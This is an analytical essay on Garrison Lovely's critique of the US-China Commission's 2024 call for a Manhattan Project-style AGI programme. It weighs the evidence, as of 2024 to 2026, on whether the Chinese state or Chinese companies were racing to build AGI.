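# Garrison Lovely's critique of the US-China Commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project

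## The commission's recommendation and Lovely's article

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a congressional advisory panel, sent Congress its annual report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. The same day the journalist Garrison Lovely published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in *Obsolete*, a newsletter about AI. Lovely searched the report for evidence that China was trying to reach AGI first and wrote that he had found none.

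The disagreement involves both a factual question and a policy question. The factual question is whether the Chinese state was racing, meaning making a deliberate, well-funded effort to reach AGI before a rival. The policy question is whether the United States should race, whatever China is doing. People can agree on one and disagree on the other, and at least one commissioner defended the recommendation without claiming to know what China was doing.

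### The commission and its 2024 report

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to monitor and report annually on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. According to its *About Us* page, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three of its twelve members for renewable two-year terms. Each party's leaders therefore choose half the members.

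The commission can only advise. It cannot pass laws, fund programmes or direct agencies, so its recommendations have no effect until someone in Congress or the executive branch takes them up. Lawmakers do listen to it, since it briefs congressional offices and helps them with legislation. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong's Reuters report on the release, described the commission as bipartisan and as "known for its hawkish policy proposals". "Hawkish" here means in favour of confronting China as a strategic rival.

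The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* opens with a letter from its chairman, Robin Cleveland, and vice chair, Reva Price, describing the commissioners' work that year. The commissioners held six public hearings and took testimony from 59 expert witnesses from government, business, universities and think tanks. They also travelled to Taiwan and Japan and received briefings, some of them classified, from executive agencies, the intelligence community and foreign officials. They put what they learned either in the public report or in a classified annex. The report is current to 11 October 2024. The commissioners made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important for Congress to act on.

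All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. Because they voted on the whole document, we can infer only that nobody disliked the AGI proposal enough to reject everything else, not how strongly each member supported it. Most of the other nine key recommendations would restrict trade or investment, such as by ending the exemption that lets packages worth under $800 enter the country duty-free or repealing China's permanent normal trade relations with the United States. The AGI recommendation differs from the others in calling for the government to build something at home.

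The proposal also appears at the start of the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. The commissioners based the chapter on consultations with experts, open-source research and one of the six hearings, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, held on 1 February 2024. Commissioner Jacob Helberg gave an opening statement at the hearing.

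### What the commissioners asked for

The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They defined AGI as systems that at least equal people in every kind of mental work and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition is close to the ordinary meaning of AGI, but the second is much more demanding and close to what AI researchers call superintelligence, which is AI well beyond the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A system could meet the first half and fall far short of the second, so it is unclear when the programme would have achieved its goal.

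(Even the wording varied. The Washington Times (2024) and the trade publication MeriTalk both quoted the commissioners as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The posted report has "surpass", so more than one version of the text may have been in circulation.)

The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally appropriates funds a year at a time, which makes it harder for companies to decide whether to build a data centre that will take several years to finish and more to pay off. With multiyear authority, an agency could commit to buying computing power or research over the life of a project, and companies could rely on that commitment when they build.

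The commissioners also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the highest priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the US government move its defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others. If a chip maker had promised its next batch of processors to a commercial cloud company and then received a DX-rated order for them from a contractor on the AGI project, the cloud company would have to wait. The commissioners did not list which items they meant, but AI depends on chips, servers, networking equipment and a great deal of electrical hardware, so the rating could affect a large part of the civilian economy.

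The commission's recommendation sets no budget or deadline and names no lead agency. It does not mention testing the system for safety or who would control it once it existed. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who came up with the idea, partly acknowledged these omissions in an interview with Axios early in 2025. He said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, but "we sort of left that to the executive branch".

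### Why "Manhattan" and not "Apollo"

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it in secret, and private companies built and operated many of its plants. In coverage of the report, Tong called it a large-scale collaboration between the government and the private sector, while The Washington Times called it a secret wartime crash project. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would lead readers to expect rather different things from an AI programme modelled on it. The second suggests a secret, state-directed effort to build a weapon before an enemy does.

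The commissioners' requests only partly fit that picture. Contracts and priority ratings would leave the work to private companies, and the recommendation doesn't call for secrecy. The requests do have a military element, since the DX rating belongs to the defence procurement system and would come from the secretary of defense. The word "racing" also implies a rival.

Critics asked why the commissioners had not chosen the Apollo programme as their model. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo was expensive, urgent and government-funded, and it was a race, in its case against the Soviet Union. But a civilian agency ran it publicly, and it landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969 rather than producing a bomb. Lovely repeated a remark he had seen on X that it was "telling" the commissioners had not called for an "Apollo Project".

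Kuiken doesn't seem to have thought the difference was important. He told Axios that the space race, Apollo and the Manhattan Project "were all contracts with industry" to reach a set objective. This is a reasonable account of how the government would buy the work, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint about the project's purpose and who would be able to see what it was doing.

The name is probably not very significant, because people in Washington use both projects as shorthand for a big national effort. President Trump listed them together as achievements of the "American century" in a March 2025 letter to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, which the White House reprinted in *A New Golden Age* (2026). The DX rating is better evidence than the word "Manhattan" that the commissioners saw AGI as a defence matter.

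There is also a case for the government involvement that the comparison implies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a paper that cites the commission's recommendation, notes that private companies have led the development of AI, whereas the state was involved early in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. The paper raises the possibility that companies cannot keep very powerful systems safe and secure by themselves. It cites research by RAND, an American policy research organisation, which found that it may be impossible without government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained AI system. Someone persuaded by this could support tight state security around AGI without wanting to use it as a weapon or race to build it.

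### Two commissioners, two arguments

At a hearing on the report, Kuiken, a former Senate aide, said, "Being the first mover on artificial general intelligence is critical," according to The Washington Times. He said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government developed it first.

Kuiken told Axios that when he "put this idea on the table", he argued that his fellow commissioners should assume China's progress might surprise them at any time, and should not count on the intelligence community to warn them that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument relies on the size of the loss if China came first and on doubts about whether anyone would see it coming, so Kuiken could have made it without any sign of a Chinese AGI programme. Its weak point is that the same reasoning would support racing against almost any capable rival,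 for almost any important technology, whatever that rival was doing.

The interviewer also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" which would need confronting. The first part of that answer doesn't address the case the interviewer had raised, in which no government controls the technology.

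Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large government contracts. He told Reuters on the day of the release that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was "critical that we take them extremely seriously". He also said that countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He suggested that faster permits for data centres might be one way for government to help, because energy supply was a bottleneck in training large AI models.

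Helberg's statement that "China is racing" is a factual claim about another government, so it needs evidence in a way that Kuiken's precautionary argument does not. Tong's Reuters story includes none. The quotation has an ellipsis between the claim and the appeal to take China seriously, so readers cannot tell whether Helberg gave a reason that Reuters left out. His job at Palantir is relevant because the commission was proposing large new government spending on AI, but it does not affect whether he was right about China. Lovely saw the quotation in the Reuters story and went to the report to look for its basis.

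### Lovely and the article

Lovely is a freelance journalist based in Brooklyn who has written for *The Nation*, *Jacobin*, *The New York Times* and *Foreign Policy*, among others. He runs *Obsolete*, which covers the economics and geopolitics of AI. His book on the AI industry, also called *Obsolete*, came out in September 2026 from OR Books and Nation Books, and its subtitle refers to the industry's "Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us". *Jacobin*'s review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), describes it as treating human obsolescence as a problem of political economy. Lovely writes as a critic of the companies that would have received the commission's contracts.

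Lovely argues that the commissioners offered no evidence for Helberg's statement, and that the few mentions of AGI in their report of nearly 800 pages all come in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also argues that China's published aims are industrial, reading the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as a description of a large and profitable AI industry rather than a project to build AGI. He lists basic technical mistakes in the report, including its two-part definition of AGI, as signs that its writers lacked expertise. He compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that turned out not to exist. Lovely writes that he is "not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI", but asks why, if solid evidence exists,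 the report left it out. Helberg had not replied to his request for comment.

Lovely also posted the article on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites whose readers closely follow the risks of advanced AI. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, wrote a long comment there asking what the United States would do with a lead of a year or so if it won. Lovely added the full comment to the end of the newsletter version and changed the headline to advertise it.

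## Whether the report showed that China was racing

Lovely's case in *Obsolete* is short enough to set out in steps:

1. Helberg told Reuters that China is racing towards AGI.
2. The commission's report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.
3. So the report contains no evidence for what Helberg said.

The conclusion is about the report. Lovely did not claim that China wasn't racing, and he said so in the article.

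The third step does not follow from the second, because the commissioners could have described a race without using the term. If they had found a central government office pooling the country's best chips and researchers to train one enormous model, that would be decent evidence for Helberg's claim, whatever they called the goal. To check the argument, we need to look for the term in the report and then examine what the commissioners found out about Chinese AI.

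### Looking for AGI

Chapter 3, on emerging technologies, is the obvious place to look for evidence that China was racing, since it opens with the recommendation. The body of the chapter mentions AGI only in the recommendation itself, on page 171. The closest phrase elsewhere is in a footnote on page 184, which cites an article on how China regulates "general-purpose artificial intelligence". That is a much weaker idea than AGI, since today's chatbots are general-purpose in the sense that people can use them for many different tasks.

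Helberg co-chaired the February 2024 hearing that fed into the chapter, and he did not mention AGI in his opening statement there either. According to the USCC transcript, he called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could "solve any puzzle". That comes close to describing AGI, but his examples were the narrower tasks of finding a flaw in software, predicting a chess move and spotting tanks in a satellite image. One of the three panels was titled "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum". A race to modernise an army differs from a race to AGI, though the two are easy to confuse.

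Helberg also argued at the hearing that the United States could not accept technological parity. China has about four times as many people, he said, so if it matched American productivity it could have four times the GDP and perhaps four times the military. He wanted "technology dominance" to be the country's "north star". Someone with this view would want the United States to reach AGI first whether or not China was trying to, so the argument helps explain why Helberg liked the recommendation but is not evidence of what the Chinese government was doing.

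### What the commissioners found about Chinese AI

The commissioners wrote that the United States and China "vie for AI supremacy" and that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts to develop advanced AI models". The second quotation is the closest the chapter comes to supporting Helberg.

The Chinese efforts described in the report don't look like a single national push towards AGI. The commissioners counted roughly 50 Chinese companies developing AI models in June 2024, and quoted the chief executive of Baidu, one of the largest, complaining that there were "too many" and that they wasted computing power. One of the government-led efforts was a language model that a state research institute had built around Xi Jinping's political philosophy, with answers drawn from a fixed pool of official documents. A footnote on WuDao 2.0, a very large model that the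 Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, mainly reports experts' doubts that its size made it any better.

The commissioners' overall verdict was that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in most of the things needed to build it:

- **Chips.** They cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. They thought China was unlikely to catch up by itself on high-end AI chips at scale, at least with current technology.
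- **Computing power.** They quoted two analysts, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who wrote that Chinese firms mostly could not amass advanced processors in the numbers American companies had.
- **Models.** More than a dozen industry insiders and leading engineers told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind American ones in generative AI. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more. Other analysts thought that by June the best Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on some measures.

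These findings count against the claim that China was about to win. They are much weaker evidence about whether it was trying to, since a country that is behind may have more reason to hurry. The chip shortage doesn't settle whether China was racing either. The commissioners pointed out that national security uses of AI probably need only a fraction of the infrastructure that the commercial market does, so a government could in principle reserve scarce chips for a priority project.

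Funding is more relevant, because a state cannot race without spending money. The commissioners cited an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. The central government had put about $6.2 billion into a national network of data centres and aimed to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. The city of Beijing was subsidising companies that bought Chinese AI chips.

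The spending is large, and a country racing to AGI would want all of it, but chips and data centres are also useful for almost everything else in a modern economy. The commissioners said the spending was for economic growth, military strength and independence from foreign suppliers. They described the "AI+" initiative, which Premier Li Qiang announced in 2024, as a plan to bring digital technology into traditional industries.

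They also thought that China's own rules might hold its models back. Companies had to test a model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to show that its answers were "safe". They also had to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. It would be odd for a government racing to build AGI to impose such requirements, although rules for public chatbots need not slow down a secret laboratory.

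Lovely is a little unfair to the chapter when he writes that he found "remarkably little analysis" of China's intentions for AI beyond its wish for an industry that could withstand American containment. The commissioners spent several pages on military uses. They reported a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, of which 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. The largest share, 38 percent, went to autonomous vehicles, and another 17 percent to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. This shows military ambition for drones and image analysis rather than AGI, and the commissioners warned that it was a dated snapshot from before ChatGPT.

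Another reason to think Lovely's third step is right is that the commissioners knew of a Chinese counterpart to the Manhattan Project but did not point to anything like it for AGI. Earlier in the same chapter, they described Project 596, the national programme through which China built its first atomic bomb in 1964, and the state research programmes that followed it in the 1980s and 1990s.

### China's 2017 plan

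Lovely also argued that China's stated aims were industrial. His main evidence was the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017, which set the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan also set a target for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by then, which Lovely gave as "about $190 billion in today's dollars". He compared this with 2030 projections from Statista, a market data company, of $155 billion for China, $224 billion for the United States and $827 billion for the world. The Chinese target was therefore only "a bit more optimistic" than the market forecast. A government expecting AGI would presumably have aimed higher, since some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person in a single year.

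At the rate the commissioners used in their chapter, 7.25 yuan to the dollar, 1 trillion yuan is about $138 billion. Lovely seems to have converted at the 2017 rate and then adjusted for inflation. A dollar bought roughly 6.8 yuan in mid-2017, which gives about $148 billion, and American prices rose by a little under 30 percent over the next seven years, which brings the figure to around $190 billion. This makes sense if the planners were thinking in 2017 prices. If they meant 1 trillion yuan in 2030 prices, the $138 billion figure is better, and the target is about 11 percent below Statista's projection instead of 23 percent above it. That would help Lovely's argument by making the target look even more ordinary.

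A bigger problem is that accounts of the plan usually give 1 trillion yuan as the target for only the "core" AI industry, with another target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries. At 7.25 yuan to the dollar, the larger figure is about $1.4 trillion, well above Statista's forecast for the global AI market. That target and the forecast aren't really comparable, since "related industries" could include many factories and cars with some AI in them. But Lovely shouldn't have concluded from the smaller figure that China's targets "would actually fall short of global dominance". His broader reading still holds, because spreading AI through the economy is an industrial goal.

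Market targets are also a poor test of whether a government wants AGI. A government could want both a profitable AI industry and AGI, and it would have little reason to include AGI in a table of revenue goals.

A commenter on one of the forums where Lovely posted the article objected that the 2017 plan, a public document, was almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, because nearly everyone had changed their mind about AI in between. If China had adopted a policy of racing, it would probably have done so recently. The same commenter doubted that China was racing yet. The commission's own chronology supports the objection. The commissioners described the plan as following a shock in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player at the board game Go. They then described a second shock in late 2022, when ChatGPT surprised the Chinese industry, which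 was too late to have influenced the plan.

Lovely conceded in reply that the plan was not the best guide to China's intentions, and pointed to newer evidence in his article. This included a Communist Party document from July 2024, which Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. It also included Xi's call for "more dialogue and cooperation" when he met President Biden in Peru that November. Lovely told readers to treat such statements with some scepticism. The commissioners were more sceptical, and described China's participation in AI safety talks as "surface-level". I think this material shows at most that China was not publicly announcing a race.

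### The errors

Lovely listed several mistakes in the report as evidence that its writers did not understand the subject well enough. Some of these mistakes matter much more than others.

The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed; ChatGPT launched on GPT-3.5. Lovely wrote that the report made this error "multiple times". In Chapter 3 it appears once, on page 180, in a sentence about how ChatGPT had surprised China's AI industry, and the wrong name doesn't affect that claim.

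On page 196 the commissioners called OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company. They were right that OpenAI could cut off Chinese users because it kept its models on its own servers, whereas a developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

Lovely also complained that the commissioners confused ChatGPT with the models behind it, and that they wrote that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", which makes no sense. Both complaints are fair, but a footnote on page 203 correctly explains that language models power tools such as ChatGPT, and that generative AI means algorithms that can create new content. Someone involved in the chapter therefore understood these things, and the mistakes look more like careless editing of a long document by several people than like ignorance. Another sign of this, which Lovely didn't list, is that on page 189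 the commissioners added 33, 28 and 22 overseas clusters of data centres and got 81 instead of 83.

The two-part definition of AGI is a different kind of error. It would matter even if the rest of the chapter had no mistakes, because it sets the programme's goal without making clear when anyone would have met it.

Lovely made the same kind of mistake as "ChatGPT-3" when he wrote that the report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes. Chapter 3 alone has 626 endnotes. He may have taken the last number in one chapter for the total, since the numbering restarts in each chapter. The mistake makes the report look much less thoroughly sourced than it is, but it doesn't damage his argument, because notes about chips, batteries and gene sequencing cannot support a claim about AGI, however many there are.

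The forum commenter thought the list of errors was beside the point, and perhaps harmful, because someone can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. Lovely answered that sloppiness should affect how seriously people take a report, and that a commission asking for an AI arms race could have found one person who knew there was no ChatGPT-3 to read the draft. Both are right. The errors are a reason to trust the commission's technical judgement less, but they aren't evidence about whether China was racing.

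### When missing evidence counts

Lovely's best reply to the commenter went further than his article. He said that the commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing was fairly convincing evidence that it wasn't.

Whether this is right depends on how likely the commissioners were to find and publish evidence of a race if it existed. To use invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing, and that the report would certainly contain no evidence of a race if there were none. If there were a 30 percent chance that the report would contain no evidence of a real race, then finding none should lower their estimate to about 23 percent. If that chance were 80 percent, their estimate should fall only to about 44 percent.

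The commissioners would probably have found evidence of a Chinese AGI programme if there had been any. They had a year, a staff and a strong motive, since such evidence would have been the best argument for their first recommendation. They also found out about city-level chip subsidies and the purposes of individual military contracts.

On the other hand, it isn't clear how hard the commission looked for evidence that China was racing. None of the hearing's three panels was about AGI, and the chapter had to cover three other technologies. The recommendation also seems to have come from Kuiken himself rather than from the research.

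Lovely asked why solid evidence, if it existed, had not made it into the report. One possible answer is that it was in the classified annex. Chapter 3 drew on open sources, so it could have left out a secret Chinese programme that American intelligence had discovered.

I don't find secrecy a very good explanation for the omission. Secrecy usually protects the source of intelligence more than the conclusion, and Helberg had already told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. If he was free to say that, it is hard to see why the commissioners could not have printed it with a note that the evidence was classified. They may have had a reason that outsiders can't see. But the public cannot give weight to evidence if nobody has told them it exists.

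The missing evidence should make a reader somewhat more doubtful that China was racing in November 2024, but it is not enough to support Lovely's comparison with the missile gap. In that case, new intelligence eventually showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. Lovely showed that Helberg's claim lacked support, which is a good reason not to base policy on it, but he had no comparable evidence about China.

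### Kuiken's argument from surprise

Kuiken avoids this dispute when he argues for the programme. In February 2025 Axios asked him whether recent advances by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made the project more urgent. He repeated his original argument that the United States should assume China would surprise it and not wait for a warning from the intelligence agencies.

People buy fire insurance without evidence that their house is on fire. Similarly, someone who put the chance of a Chinese AGI programme at one in ten could still support an American one, if they thought coming second would be disastrous and the American programme would not itself do too much harm.

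Lovely's search of the report doesn't refute Kuiken's argument, because Kuiken never expected the evidence to turn up in time. But that argument doesn't support Helberg's claim that the race was already happening. Kuiken expected a surprise about "how advanced China is and how quickly they're moving", and a private company could cause that surprise without the Chinese state deciding to race.

Good news has no effect on a plan made this way. Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, told Axios he would worry more if Americans were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". That is a reasonable fear, but the missile gap shows that a country can also overestimate a rival, and it took better intelligence to reveal that mistake. If officials decide in advance that they cannot rely on intelligence to detect a Chinese lead, they also need to decide what would persuade them that China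 isn't ahead.

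## What would count as China racing, and the evidence since

"China is racing towards AGI" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The state directs a crash programme to build AGI | A lead agency or company, a very large budget, and a project that takes up much of the country's computing power |
| The state funds AGI research among many other things | Institutes, grants or local plans that name AGI as a goal |
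| Chinese companies aim at AGI | Statements by their leaders, backed by spending on bigger and better models |
| Chinese companies follow American ones closely | Models that match American ones within months |

Only a crash programme would mean that China was already doing what the commission wanted the United States to do. The other three claims could all be true without one.

Lovely drew part of this distinction on LessWrong, where he posts as garrison. He wrote that China racing as a country differs from Chinese companies "fast following", which means letting others make the first breakthrough and then copying it quickly and cheaply. The two are easy to confuse because the American companies are openly trying to build AGI, so a company that copies whatever they do will end up working on AGI too, whatever its government wants.

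### Lovely's test

In 2025 the LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected predictions that its writer thought had badly underestimated China. Lovely objected that he hadn't made a bad prediction, since he had only said the commission's report contained no evidence of a race. The writer asked him what it would take to change his mind.

Lovely answered that if either government were racing, it would probably take "some dramatic action like consolidating large amounts of compute" in nationalised or government-contracted projects. His example came from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which China builds an enormous data centre at its largest nuclear power plant for an invented company, DeepCent. In the story, a group led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the site. Lovely invited his critic to suggest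 other thresholds.

This test is good in some ways, because data centres of that size are hard to hide and the same standard applies to both countries. Lovely said that the United States wasn't racing either, although some American companies were, with varying amounts of government support. The commission's own proposal would count as racing under this test if the contracts were big enough. But the test would detect a race late, because a government could decide to race and then spend a year ordering chips and equipment before outsiders noticed.

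The critic disagreed, replying that China didn't need a "massive centralized strategy" to be in a race, that it had "obviously caught up", and that arguing about the word "race" was a distraction. Someone who worries about powerful Chinese AI may well care more about how good the models are than about who ordered their development.

But catching up is evidence of following closely, not necessarily of intending to build AGI. Another commenter asked for evidence that Chinese labs or the Communist Party were trying to build AGI, rather than making useful AI and keeping up with the West while doubting its predictions. The critic replied that Chinese models were as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and open source. The commenter pointed out that someone can want good language models without believing in AGI, which seems right.

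### What Gwern took from Hsu

Gwern's November 2024 comment on Lovely's article, best known for asking what the United States would do after winning, started with a description of China. Gwern's source was Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who had just spent three weeks in the country and described his conversations there in *Letter from Shanghai*, an episode of his podcast. Gwern found the account interesting because Hsu had been predicting for years that China would overtake the West in science and technology.

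In the version that Obsolete reprinted, Gwern wrote that Chinese researchers preferred safe, incremental work but were excellent at following up once the government gave them a clear target. The leadership was focused on chips, Taiwan and demographics, and nobody would risk a billion dollars on a single model without enthusiastic approval from the very top. "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race," Gwern wrote. China would let the Americans reach AGI first and then sell it for less, as the Chinese carmaker BYD has done with electric cars after Tesla.

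Larks (2024) reposted the comment on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. A user called 1a3orn objected that it was a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu and quoted the transcript. Hsu had found "quiet confidence" among the academics, investors and technologists he met, as Gwern reported. But they were confident that China would do the AI training it needed and would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Hsu said China had national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and supply the power. The people he spoke to weren't very worried that China might have to wait years for its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips.

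Gwern had interpreted the quiet confidence as apathy, but in the transcript it sounds more like that of people who have a plan. Hsu later clarified on X that government and industry were coordinating "to stay at the frontier in AI/AGI/ASI", and Lovely, to his credit, posted the clarification under the same thread. Hsu also said that fewer people in China expected AI to transform everything suddenly, and certainly none in top government jobs, which fits Gwern's account well.

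Hsu's account is therefore evidence of close following and a good deal of state investment, but not of a crash programme to reach AGI first. The evidence is weak, because Hsu was reporting private conversations with unnamed people and said he couldn't go into detail. Gwern was summarising those conversations second-hand, and admitted in a longer piece, *The State of Chinese AI*, that he knew no Mandarin.

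### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, about a month after Gwern's comment, and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering, and it was cheap to use. According to *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), a review of the year by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, R1 made many people in Silicon Valley rethink their bets on ever larger models and their assumption that America would dominate.

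DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, so R1's success was evidence about Chinese companies rather than the Chinese state. It was very good evidence that those companies could follow closely, and others soon released strong models of their own.

In the 2025 exchange on LessWrong, Lovely said that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were impressive but hadn't advanced the frontier of what AI could do. He said they might have made a given level of ability cheaper, but this was hard to judge without knowing how efficiently the American companies used their chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models, or in the later Chinese model Kimi K2, that China uses computing power more efficiently.

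Lovely conceded that part of Gwern's comment didn't "hold up as well" after DeepSeek. He also thought DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI and had "changed the landscape a lot". The second concession matters more to his argument because it is about the state. He still didn't think DeepSeek was evidence of China racing.

Gwern's longer piece makes it possible to check the pessimism about Chinese AI more carefully. Gwern called it an "extreme bear case" and told readers to look again after 6, 12 and 18 months:

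- **After six months,** where did the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate come from? R1 is an awkward answer for Gwern, although DeepSeek was itself following o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in September 2024.
- **After twelve months,** was the world's best AI data centre in mainland China? It was not.
- **After eighteen months,** were people using a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it was undeniably better? Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were behind the best American ones by "several months or more".

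Gwern was right about who would lead but too pessimistic about whether a Chinese lab could produce something others wanted to copy. These tests provide little evidence of the Chinese government's aims.

### The best case on each side

In April 2025 ChinaTalk published *An anon asks the question*, a debate about China's intent between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a Skeptic who doesn't.

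The Believer points out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of "artificial general intelligence" in spring 2023. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, described it as AI that can do many kinds of task and is still at an early stage. The industry ministry then funded work on "AGI" in the same round as the metaverse and humanoid robots. The AGI projects were meant to produce data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

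The Skeptic's comparison is persuasive because nobody would try to beat OpenAI to AGI with about one percent of the chips, which shows that officials didn't take the slogan seriously.

The Believer has a stronger case on companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal and promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had invested in total over the previous ten.

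The Skeptic answers that this is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent almost $78 billion in 2024. That is a fair point about Alibaba's chances, but it doesn't make Wu any less sincere. Not every company agreed with him. The head of Baidu said that AGI was still far off and that nobody knew how to get there.

They also disagree about why China had no giant clusters. The Believer blames American export controls, which kept the best chips out. The Skeptic says China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across small sites that were often partly idle. The Skeptic argues that if anyone powerful had believed AGI was close, they would have brought the chips together.

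The scattering of chips is the best argument that China had no crash programme, since the state could have pooled them and didn't. It isn't conclusive, because Gwern noticed the same scattering and attributed it partly to the embargo: smugglers can bring in chips a few at a time but can't easily assemble a large, well-integrated data centre. Still, Lovely's test requires pooling, and it hadn't happened.

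State funding doesn't settle the question in the Believer's favour either. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and named computing centres as a priority. But the money was also for robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and the Skeptic doubts that cautious state bankers would gamble on AGI. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent only $300 million, across dozens of small research projects.

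ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found "no moonshot AGI project, no centralized push". It would reconsider if the government or big investors began radically concentrating resources and changed how they talked in public, which is close to Lovely's test.

The Chinese state funds some AGI research. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives that pool computing power and data for research on large models, though the intended uses are mostly in areas such as health care and city management. In March 2025, state-led funds invested in Zhipu, whose founder talks about planning for AGI. The government-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has had AGI in its name since 2020. Its founding director, Song-Chun Zhu, has argued for systems that learn from small amounts of data, a very different approach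 from the enormous training runs of American companies.

### From 2025 to late 2026

Chinese companies have since become more open about their ambitions. In September 2025, Wu gave a speech about transformative AI. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) is a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about an NBC News story. It describes Alibaba's embrace of AGI and superintelligence as challenging the common view that China cares only about practical uses. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers AGI-Next, a January summit in Beijing where leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke.

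By June the discussion had turned to AI that improves itself. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. The headline describes "China" as racing, but the racers are companies, and this kind of wording mixes up the four claims.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba looks like an exception. The distinction also exists outside the companies. A scientist interviewed by China Daily in February 2026 described AGI as a tool with broad uses and superintelligence as something like a living being that people might not be able to control. Someone who thinks this way could want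 AI that matches humans, as in the first half of the commission's definition, without wanting AI that surpasses them.

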